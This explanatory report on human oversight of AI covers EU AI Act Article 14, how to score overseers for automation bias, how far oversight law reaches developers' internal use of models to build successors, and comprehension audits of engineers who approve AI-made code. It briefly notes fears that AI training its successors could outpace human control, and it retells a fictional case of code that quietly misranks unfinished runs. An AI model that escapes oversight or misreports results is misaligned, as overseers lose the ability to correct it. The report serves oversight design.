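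They propose combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it would miss the most worrying case, a company whose checklist is clear, complete and entirely positive but whose overseers catch almost nothing. To address this, an inspector could also test a random sample of the companies that pass the checklist.

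Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best available. Small companies may also avoid AI altogether because they cannot tell whether they would comply.

### A worked example

Suppose the supermarket chain gives one recruiter 200 of the software's recommendations to check. The testers know that 20 are wrong because the software misread an applicant's qualifications. The recruiter flags 30 recommendations, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

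| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter flags it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Recruiter accepts it | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

When a system's errors are rare, a person can get a high accuracy score by accepting every recommendation without reading it. The recruiter judged 174 of the 200 recommendations correctly, an accuracy of 87%. Accepting all 200 would have scored 90%, because 180 were right.

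Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a better description. It starts with two rates:

- hit rate = errors caught ÷ all errors = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60
- false-alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs = 18 ÷ 180 = 0.10

It then combines them into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

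Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a proportion of one half, positive above that and negative below. In this model, each recommendation looks suspicious to the recruiter to some degree, and the recruiter flags those above a cutoff. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A recruiter who flagged recommendations at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

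d′ measures how well the recruiter can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, separately from how willing the recruiter is to flag them. Suppose the chain tells the recruiter to be more suspicious, and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%. If d′ stayed the same, the hit rate would rise from 60% to about 84%. The recruiter would catch 17 errors instead of 12, but would also flag 54 correct recommendations instead of 18. A regulator that saw only the hit rate would record a large improvement, even though the recruiter understood the software no better than before.

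Oversight with the same score can also be harmful or useful depending on what the chain does with flagged recommendations. If it reverses them all, it ends up with the eight errors the recruiter missed and 18 new ones, for a total of 26, compared with 20 without the recruiter. If it carefully reviews them instead, the recruiter is valuable, because the chain has to re-examine only 30 applications to find 12 of the 20 errors.

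The small sample is a more serious weakness. With 12 hits out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 39% to 78% (Wilson's method). A recruiter who catches 70% of errors in the long run would catch 12 or fewer out of 20 nearly a quarter of the time, and one who catches only half would catch 12 or more about as often. The interval for d′ is also wide, from roughly 0.9 to 2.1. The interval for the false-alarm rate is narrower, from 6% to 15%, because there were 180 chances to make a false alarm.

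A test with more errors would narrow the range. If the recruiter caught 60 out of 100, the interval would run from about 50% to 69%. But if one recommendation in ten contained an error, the recruiter would have to check 1,000 recommendations, which would take more than two working weeks at five minutes each. Even the small test takes nearly 17 hours. If the provider updated its software every month and the chain repeated the small test after each update, every recruiter would spend about 200 hours a year on tests.

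A company that only needs a score for the whole team could reduce the cost by pooling results across recruiters. It could also mix planted errors into ordinary work, using something like the Spanish forced error mode. Recruiters would then spend extra time only on the planted cases, but somebody would have to re-examine the real recommendations they flagged to see which flags were false alarms. Mixing in the errors would also bring the test closer to normal conditions, because people may look harder when they expect one error in ten than when they meet one in a thousand.

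The calculation depends on knowing which 20 recommendations are wrong. This is easy to establish when the system has misread a qualification, but much harder when the possible error is unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier work by Langer and others, in which a provider treats selection as fair if a minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's rule. With such small groups, inviting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%. The employer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. Before scoring an overseer who accepted the result, testers would have to decide whether accepting it was a mistake or a defensible judgement.

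### Automation bias

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than they deserve. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other.

Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task complexity, interface design and accountability for decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and most of the training, but Article 14(4)(b) is addressed to the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because the competence and support required by Article 26(2) should include protection against automation bias, given the importance of that risk in the Act. They also fear that providers will think they can meet the duty just by notifying people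 of the risk. A warning on the login screen does little to prevent automation bias in a recruiter who has to review 300 applications in a morning.

Proving a breach would be hard. A recruiter who accepts one bad recommendation may have trusted the software too much, or may have read the application carefully and made an ordinary mistake. Telling these apart requires evidence from many decisions, and ideally an experiment. For example, the chain could show some recruiters the applications with the software's recommendations and others the same applications without them. If the first group missed more of the qualifications that the software had misread, the recommendations would be the likely cause.

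Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting a case in this way would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. If a recruiter accepted 170 recommendations in 20 minutes, or about seven seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that no real review took place. An expert could conclude much less from a slower pace, because time is only a proxy for review.

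A provider that fears liability for over-reliance may also design its software to make overseers reject too much of its output. Recruiters would then reject some good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the applicants. In the worked example, such a design would move the recruiter's cutoff without changing d′. Article 14 does not mention this danger. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error.

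They also identify a gap in the Act. Some systems on the Annex III list fall outside the high-risk category if the provider itself concludes that they pose no significant risk. One ground for this exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But a reviewer who trusts the software too much is not reviewing properly, and once the provider has claimed the exemption, Article 14 no longer applies.

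Data protection law offers a precedent for looking at what overseers do in practice. In the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether an automated score had been decisive in the final decision, even where a person had the formal power to depart from it. A court taking the same approach to Article 14 would ask how often recruiters disagreed with the software and whether they were right to.

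### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) goes beyond the problem of measuring oversight and argues that people cannot perform the oversight such policies assume. If he is right, a legal duty to have an overseer could do harm. A public body might adopt a faulty system it would otherwise have rejected, trusting an official to catch the mistakes, and then blame the official for any that get through. Before the Act existed, the European Parliament also warned, in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that using a human to correct AI is not feasible in all cases.

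Research on automation bias supports part of this objection, but companies can change many of the causes of that bias. They can give recruiters fewer applications per hour, redesign the screen, or ask for a written reason before showing the software's ranking. Langer and colleagues also treat oversight as a matter of design, which includes the technology, the selection and training of overseers, and their working conditions. They suggest experiments that compare designs. On this view, if overseers score poorly, the company has reason to change the job before concluding that nobody can do it.

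This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it makes evidence more important, because a company that could improve its oversight may not have done so. Laux and Ruschemeier also stress that the causes of automation bias in high-risk systems, and the remedies for it, are still uncertain. They recommend that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, so that companies would have to keep up with it. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, but they expect little support for requiring this of every high-risk system because of the cost. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This would be better than asking whether the overseer has seen a warning, but it would not show whether a particular team catches errors.

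For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum. If each person caught 60% of false matches, as the recruiter did with errors, and their mistakes were independent, only 16% of false matches would get past both. But two people who look at the same image and trust the same software will tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure would probably be higher. A test would have to measure the pair together here too, because their individual scores don't measure how much their mistakes overlap.

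## Whether oversight law reaches AI developers' own research

Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably does not apply when an AI developer uses one model to build the next, because the Act's high-risk list does not include AI research. Other EU rules may cover this internal use, and a California law expressly does. These laws require developers to assess or describe risks, but not to show that their staff understand the work.

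Suppose the invented developer has trained a model, A, but not released it. Its engineers in San Francisco and Paris use A to write the training code for a successor, B, which the company plans to sell. Internal use before release is common. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Google DeepMind has reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, made training those models more efficient.

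### Putting a system into service for one's own use

The AI Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, even if they don't sell it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", according to the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the provision on the Act's scope. A developer that gives its Paris engineers access to A seems to put it into service. Pistillo adds that the Act's definition of an AI system is the same whether employees or customers use it. He still treats the question as open because the Act does not clearly state that it covers internal use.

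The location of the engineers also matters. If only the San Francisco office used A, the company's own use would be outside the EU. The Act could still apply if the output of A "is used in the Union", for example if engineers in San Francisco sent the training code to colleagues in Paris for further work. A company could therefore try to avoid the Act by keeping both A and its output away from its European staff.

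How the Act applies is less clear if only B enters the EU. A wrote much of the code that produced B, but a finished model does not fit easily among the Act's examples of output, which are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed specifically, and put into service, "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The developer might argue that building B is research, but the exclusion covers A only if A had no other purpose both when the company developed it and when it put it into service. If the legal department also uses A to draft contracts, the exclusion does not apply. Recital 25, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that other systems that "may be used for the conduct of any research and development activity" remain subject to the Act.

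The research must also be scientific. Recital 25 treats scientific and product-oriented research differently, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year. Scaling up or improving a production process counts as product-oriented.

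Pistillo's examples of scientific AI research include training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model computes internally. His examples of product-oriented research include making better use of computer chips and finding training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems. Writing training code for a model that the company plans to sell is much closer to the product-oriented examples.

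Pistillo acknowledges that the chemical analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A project's purpose can also change, since a company may later build a product on a method its researchers developed out of curiosity. These problems would matter in a dispute about an interpretability team, but they would do little for a developer that intended to sell B from the start.

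The developer has a better argument if it builds a separate research agent around A and uses it only for scientific work. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that the word "or" could exempt such an agent even if the underlying model has many other uses. The developer would still have to show that the agent's work was scientific.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the company puts them into service or on the market. B is still in development, so work on it falls outside the Act. A is already in service, and Pistillo reads the exclusion as covering the development of a model before its first use, but not the use of a finished model to do research.

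The developer could reply that A writes training code for B, which is plainly a development activity "regarding" B. The wording allows this reading, but it is hard to reconcile with recital 25. If the exclusion covered every AI tool that helps to develop an unreleased model, hardly any AI system used in AI research would remain subject to the Act. The recital's sentence about such systems would still apply in other fields, such as drug research, so the developer's reading is not absurd. Pistillo's reading seems better because it lets both provisions apply to AI research.

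### The high-risk list

Even if the Act covers A, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list of high-risk uses, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. None of the uses is software development or AI research. The other way to count as high-risk is to be part of a product that EU safety laws regulate, such as a medical device, and this doesn't fit a coding model either.

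The best argument that Article 14 applies relies on the employment category, which includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If A also chose which engineer reviews each change, based on how many errors each engineer caught last month, it would be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat worker management as a high-risk category of its own, so it would not matter that A plays no part in hiring.

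A regulator could then argue that Article 14 applies to A as a whole. The article requires the provider to enable overseers to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, and A's most important capacity is writing code. Under Article 14(2), oversight also aims to reduce risks to health and safety, and a hidden error in B's training code could create such a risk once people use B.

The argument against is stronger. Article 14(2) concerns risks from the high-risk system when people use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, and A is high-risk because of its role in managing staff. The overseer would mainly need to understand how A assigns work and whether it treats engineers fairly. The company could also move task allocation to a separate, simpler tool. That tool would then be the high-risk system, and A could continue to write training code without being subject to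 Article 14.

The employment category may also cover AI systems that measure engineers' comprehension. A company might have an AI system quiz its engineers about recent changes, grade their explanations as Qiao and colleagues' AI graders did, and pass the scores to their managers. That system would probably be high-risk because it would evaluate workers' performance. Article 14 would then require human oversight of the AI that tests the engineers, but not of the AI that writes the training code.

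The European Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation. According to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. AI research would probably need a new area, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028. When it consulted member states about the listed uses, many saw no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it was too early to amend rules that did not yet apply.

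### Duties on general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A frontier developer's unreleased model would very likely exceed that number.

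For models, however, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, not to putting them into service. It defines placing on the market as the first supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo considers whether this could include a developer giving a model to its own staff, since EU product guidance equates commercial activity with a business-related context. But he doubts that anyone would naturally call internal use "placing on the market", and this reading would leave little difference between that term and "putting into service".

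He finds another argument more persuasive. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. To be useful in research, A needs access to code, computing power and other tools, and giving it that access makes it part of a system. If the system is in service in Paris, the duties on models would apply.

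Under the same recital, the duties "in any case" do not apply to a provider's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential" to supplying others with a product or service, and its use does not affect people's rights. The phrase "in any case" suggests that this exception takes priority over the rule about systems. According to the FAQ, which summarises the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), internal use also counts as placing on the market when the process is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU.

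Whether the rules cover A may therefore depend on the meaning of "essential". The developer could argue that its engineers used to write training code by hand and could do so again. The Commission could answer that a company merging 5,000 AI-made changes a week could not finish B anywhere near its planned schedule without A. This answer becomes stronger as a company automates more of its research. A developer that publicly reports that AI writes over 80% of its merged code, as Anthropic does, would struggle to call AI coding inessential to its products. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

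If the rules cover A, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, deals more directly with AI research.

| Part of the Code | What a signatory must do | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3 | Consider the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk | The developer evaluates how much of the work on B model A could do by itself |
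| Measures 1.2 and 4.2 | Assess risks throughout a model's life, and continue developing or using it only if they are acceptable | The developer decides whether the risks from A are acceptable before using it further |
| Measure 7.1 | Describe how it uses the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" | The report on A discloses that A writes training code for B |
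| Measure 7.3 | Describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with other AI | The report on B mentions A if A will help to improve B |

Some of these duties would affect the project even if the rules did not cover A, because the company plans to sell B. Pistillo explains that the duty to assess systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including development before release. If A might introduce serious errors into B's training code, the developer would have good reason to include that risk in its assessment of B. It would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that B's training will exceed the computing threshold, which could be months before B goes on sale.

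None of the provisions in the table requires anyone to show that staff understand the training code. Measure 7.1 mentions "oversight", but the word there refers to using one model to oversee others.

Measure 4.2 gives the AI Office more room to ask about human understanding. A company that considers A's risks acceptable because its engineers review the code is relying on those engineers to notice errors. The AI Office could reasonably ask for evidence that they do, and the results of a seeded-defect test would be a good answer. But a company could instead rely on automated monitors or on limits to what A can access, and then the AI Office might never ask about its engineers' understanding.

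### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) avoids most of the difficulty over scope. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large frontier developers assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models. If A is such a model, the requirement applies regardless of whether the company ever sells it, whether the research is scientific or whether A is essential to a product.

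The duty covers only catastrophic risk, which excludes most errors that reviewers look for. It might cover an error that disables a safeguard against helping to make weapons, but it would not cover one that makes B slightly worse at arithmetic. Under the quoted words, the company also decides how to manage the risk. It could test A for dangerous behaviour, restrict its permissions and monitor its actions without checking what any engineer knows. As under the Code, the engineers' understanding is relevant only if the company relies on their review to keep the risk low.

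Other American measures that Pistillo describes also focus on what AI can do. In a 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden directed the Department of Commerce to concentrate on testing several capabilities, including the ability to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". Developers' safety policies contain similar thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's had one for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its teams focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

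These thresholds are useful for deciding when stronger safeguards are due, but they are poor substitutes for measuring how well people understand a model's work. Engineers might fully understand a highly capable model's work because they review it carefully and its explanations are clear. If they approved a much weaker model's changes without reading them, the company would have an oversight problem long before the model reached any threshold.

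### Whether the law should reach further

From December 2027, a supermarket chain that uses high-risk software to rank job applicants must assign oversight to competent people, but an AI developer has no equivalent duty when its engineers approve changes to the training of a model that millions of people may use. Pistillo similarly points out that if internal general-purpose models fell outside the Act, it would regulate some less capable AI systems that companies use internally, but not the most capable ones.

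There is also a case for acting before release. By the time B goes on sale, the developer may have merged tens of thousands of changes, and some of the engineers who knew the reasons for them may have left. An inspector could still test B's behaviour but would find it much harder to learn how the company built it. Pistillo notes that some researchers fear that AI systems which train their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand, audit or control the results. The case for earlier checks doesn't depend on that forecast, because even an ordinary bug in training code is easier to fix while someone still remembers what the code was for.

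Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Confidential reporting, which Chan and colleagues also favour where staff privacy is at stake, would keep the results from competitors. But an inspector verifying a score must still see at least some of the code and the engineers' answers, so the inspector's security has to be good enough to protect this material.

Research freedom is a strong objection, even for companies of this size. Recital 25 states that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research. Researchers abandon many ideas within days, and it would be wasteful to make them prove that they understand every line of code they are about to delete. A narrower duty could apply only to code used to train a model the company intends to deploy. This would exempt most exploratory work, although companies and regulators would still argue about when an experiment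 becomes part of a product.

The most serious objection is that nobody has a workable test. Regulators have not decided how to test overseers under Article 14, even for recruiters who make the same kind of decision hundreds of times. Changes to training code vary far more than recruiters' decisions, and the existing comprehension experiments did not cover them. If a law required a minimum score now, companies might use easy quizzes, and the regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting them.

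Two-minute approvals could satisfy a rule that requires a certain amount of human involvement, though such a rule might seem simpler. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of requirement as something policymakers may have to decide on.

A duty to disclose would be easier to defend for now. Companies that follow the Code already have to report how they use AI to develop their models. The Commission could seek to have the same reports state how each company checks that its reviewers understand AI-made changes, and what it found. This would not require a pass mark, and a company that had never tested its reviewers would have to say so.

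## Testing engineers on randomly chosen AI-made changes

A developer could check its reviewers' understanding by randomly selecting merged AI-made changes and asking the responsible engineers to explain them. No AI developer appears to run such audits. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose the closest published design in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They know of no published regime for frontier AI that requires evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building before development continues. No company has yet tried their proposal, though a developer could be doing something similar without disclosing it.

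Bodkin and colleagues propose examining whole pieces of work, such as a new training recipe, and questioning the team behind each one. The design below adapts their approach to single changes, because a company can list those and pick from them at random.

### Drawing the changes

Each week, the invented developer lists everything it has merged, including human-written changes, because labels for AI-made changes are unreliable. The Linux kernel project requires an "Assisted-by" line on AI-assisted contributions, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). But when Bodkin and colleagues searched open-source projects for traces of AI, they found that some coding tools leave no mark by default, and that a common way of combining commits erases the marks other tools leave. If only labeled changes could be drawn, engineers might omit the label from the changes they understood least. It is safer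 to draw from all merges and then discard the human-written ones. If 80% of changes are AI-made, the developer has to draw about 75 changes to get 60 AI-made ones.

The company should also sort the changes by risk. If 5% of them affect training data, training objectives or safety monitoring, a simple random draw of 60 would include only about three, so the company should draw more heavily from that group. The files that a change touches should determine its risk group, since an engineer could otherwise call their own change harmless.

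The examiner draws a change only after it has been merged, because an engineer who knew in advance which change would be picked could read it with special care. The merge record also shows who approved the change. Oertel and colleagues found that people who had prompted for code knew it better than strangers did, so a company that questioned only the prompters would overstate what its reviewers know. The examiner questions the person who approved the change, because the company relies on that approval. If only an automated system approved it, the change counts as unexplained.

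### The interview

The examiner comes from outside the engineer's reporting line and studies the change beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer external auditors who work inside the company for months. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

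Suppose the draw picks a change that removes near-duplicate documents from the training data. A 45-minute interview could have four parts.

| Part | Minutes | Question | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 5 | Why did the team need this change? | Explains what harm the duplicates did |
| Mechanism | 15 | How does the code decide that two documents are duplicates? | Explains the comparison, the cutoff and which copy survives |
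| Predicted failures | 10 | What happens to short documents that share a long legal notice? | Correctly predicts that the code will delete most of them |
| Seeded defect | 15 | This copy contains one error. Where is it? | Finds the reversed comparison that keeps duplicates and deletes originals |

For the third part, the examiner can run the code on a small example after the engineer has committed to a prediction. *Faster but Not Wiser* proposes that coding assistants should ask programmers to predict a test result before running the test, and the same method gives the examiner a definite answer to score the prediction against. The seeded defect goes into a separate copy of the code that never reaches production.

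The company should report one explanation score for the first three parts and a separate result for the seeded defects. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, some types of question showed a large loss of understanding and one showed none, so a single combined score could hide a weakness.

The rubric sets the topics and the standard for an adequate answer in advance, but the examiner must be free to ask follow-up questions. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate why with a fictional case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built a tool that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on. The team lead explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where that happens. The code instead fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first.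 Nobody in the room knows whether one ever has. The lead's colleagues had reviewed every change to the tool, and all its automated checks had passed.

The standard also has to be realistic. Bodkin and colleagues expect thorough knowledge of a project's design, code and process, and good familiarity with its results, but they don't expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. In their second fictional case, an engineer cannot say what caused an odd benchmark result and draws a weak conclusion from a repeat run. She still passes, because she knows what she did, what might have gone wrong and what she left unresolved. Bodkin and colleagues treat her mistake as poor scientific judgement, which keeps the score focused on understanding, but two reasonable graders could easily disagree about whether she should pass.

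For that reason, two raters should score each interview separately before they compare notes. Suppose each passes 51 of the 60 explanations, but they disagree about six. Their 90% agreement would meet the target that Bodkin and colleagues set for a pilot. However, much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two raters who each passed 85% of the explanations at random would agree about three-quarters of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

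The pass rate also depends on how the company treats the disputed cases. It is 80% (48 engineers) if both raters must pass an engineer, and 90% (54 engineers) if one is enough. The company therefore has to choose a rule, such as letting a third rater decide, before it sees the scores.

### What 60 interviews can show

Suppose the company first ignores risk groups and draws 60 changes at random over a quarter, or about five a week. The third rater splits the disputed cases evenly, so the final score is 51 out of 60, or 85%. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share, where p is the observed share, n is the number of interviews and z is 1.96:

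- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.829
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.090

The interval runs from about 74% to 92%. The result also gives a rough estimate of the company's cognitive debt. The company merges about 65,000 AI-made changes in a quarter. If the responsible engineers cannot adequately explain 15% of them, that is nearly 10,000 changes, with an interval of about 5,000 to 17,000.

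To make the stronger claim, with 95% confidence, that engineers can explain at least 95% of changes, the company needs 59 passes in 59 interviews. If the true share were exactly 95%, the chance of 59 straight passes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 interviews it would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. A single failure raises the required number of interviews to 93. A company whose engineers could explain 98% of changes would still have only a 30% chance of 59 straight passes.

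Small samples are much better at exposing a widespread problem than a rare one. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance.

Trends are harder to detect. With 60 interviews in each of two quarters, the company would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant decline only if the true share fell from 85% to about 63%. An observed drop from 85% one quarter to 78% the next would be weak evidence of a real decline.

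Now suppose the company draws more heavily from the risky changes and again gets 51 passes.

| Risk group | Share of all AI-made changes | Drawn | Explained | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Medium | 25% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 64–95% |
| Low | 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40–89% |

The sample's overall rate is still 85%, but it is no longer a good estimate for the whole codebase, because low-risk changes make up 70% of all changes and only a sixth of the sample. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all changes gives about 75%, with an interval of roughly 55% to 95%. The company has learned more about the changes that matter most, but its estimate of the overall rate is less precise. It should publish the three rates separately, and an inspector should distrust a single total.

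Missed interviews can also distort the score. If four of the nine failures were engineers who never turned up, leaving them out would raise the result from 85% (51 out of 60) to 91% (51 out of 56). Bodkin and colleagues would put the work on hold until the interview takes place. The simplest rule for the statistics is to count a missed interview as a failure and state how many there were.

These intervals all assume the results are independent. If one hurried engineer approved ten of the 60 changes, the failures may cluster, and the real uncertainty would then be larger than the intervals show.

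The interviews take 45 hours a quarter, or 135 person-hours with one engineer and two raters in each. Preparation probably takes longer. If each rater needs two hours to study a change, that adds 240 person-hours, for a total of 375. By comparison, spending fifteen minutes reviewing each AI-made change takes about 16,000 person-hours a quarter.

Audits of larger pieces of work each take far more time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time staff spend training the auditors and setting up their access. One of their audits can cover hundreds of commits, so it might show that engineers can explain each change but not how the changes work together, which an audit of single changes would miss.

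### Notice, delay and AI help

The conditions of the interview determine what the score means.

| Conditions | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Within a week of the merge, no notice of which change, no AI | What the engineer probably knew when approving it |
| Same, but with a day's notice | How well the engineer can learn the change in a day |
| Six months after the merge, no notice, no AI | What would be left for an engineer called to an incident |
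| AI help allowed | How well the engineer and the AI work together |

The first set of conditions is best for supporting a claim about informed approval. The engineer can look at the code, because nobody reviews code from memory, but can't ask an AI system what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues similarly let participants use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. The auditors can use AI to prepare but must understand the work well enough to run the meeting themselves.

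Engineers could fairly object that testing them without AI is artificial, since they work with it all day. If the company wants to know whether its normal review process catches errors, it should allow AI. But the assistant might then find the seeded defect by itself, and the engineer would get the credit. The company could run some interviews with AI help and test the AI alone on the same defects. If the AI alone finds 80% and the engineer with AI finds 81%, the engineer adds very little.

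### Crammed and borrowed explanations

Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice to prevent cramming. This makes sense for a project with hundreds of commits, but it doesn't work for a single change, which an engineer with a day's notice could study for an hour, four times as long as a fifteen-minute review. The company should instead book interview slots in advance and reveal the change only when the interview starts.

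Crammed knowledge has some value, because an engineer who can learn a change in an hour can probably repair it, but it doesn't show that the approval was informed. Bodkin and colleagues want to grade what people understood when they did the work, so they ask participants to disclose anything they learned afterwards and check the answers against records from the time. Disclosure depends on honesty. Also, an engineer who understood a change in March but forgot it by June looks much like one who never read it, which is a good reason to hold the interview within a week.

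The engineer could also have memorised an explanation that an AI wrote. The explanation would probably cover the purpose and mechanism, as summaries usually do. It is less likely to help with an unusual input, and it can't reveal a defect that the examiner planted later. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they used AI tools to help them understand code, and some may have learned a lot that way. The examiner has no reason to mark an answer down just because the engineer learned it from an AI, as long as the engineer can reason from it. The engineer could also get live help during the interview, as some people do when they cheat in professional exams, so the examiner should supply the computer and hold the interview in person.

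Engineers could also prepare by reading every change carefully before approving it, in case the examiner picks it. That would be an excellent result. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to happen to some extent, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

### Evidence that these tests detect something

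An audit is useful only if people who understand a change score better than people who don't. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants found 88.5% of the seeded defects in self-written code, 80% in AI-assisted code and 66.9% in unseen code. False alarms made up 2.4% of their marks on self-written code, 3.4% on AI-assisted code and 12.7% on unseen code.

The participants' AI-assisted and self-written programs had all passed the researchers' tests before the defects were added, so test results alone would have shown no difference between them. Participants' ratings of their own understanding differed only modestly. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 24 gave themselves the top score for the self-written code and 17 for the AI-assisted code.

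Participants who pasted more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the AI's code also took longer to find each defect. One would expect this if the test measures engagement with the code. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

An audit would need many seeded defects to detect effects this small. With one defect per change, a company would need about 285 defects in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 88.5% and 80%. It would need about 175 per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 66.9%.

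General skill also affects the score, so a highly skilled engineer who never read a change might outscore a less skilled one who studied it closely. In Oertel and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of self-rated coding ability was associated with 37% less time per defect, a bigger effect than the 22% difference between self-written and AI-assisted code. Balepur and colleagues found that students' scores on a background quiz strongly predicted their understanding of their own code, whether or not they used an agent.

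The company can correct for this by also asking each engineer to find a defect in a similar change that somebody else approved. If engineers find 80% of defects in the changes they approved and only 60% in the unfamiliar ones, they have probably been reading what they approve. If the second figure is 78%, they have learned almost nothing about a change by approving it. At fifteen minutes each, the extra tests would add 45 person-hours, plus preparation.

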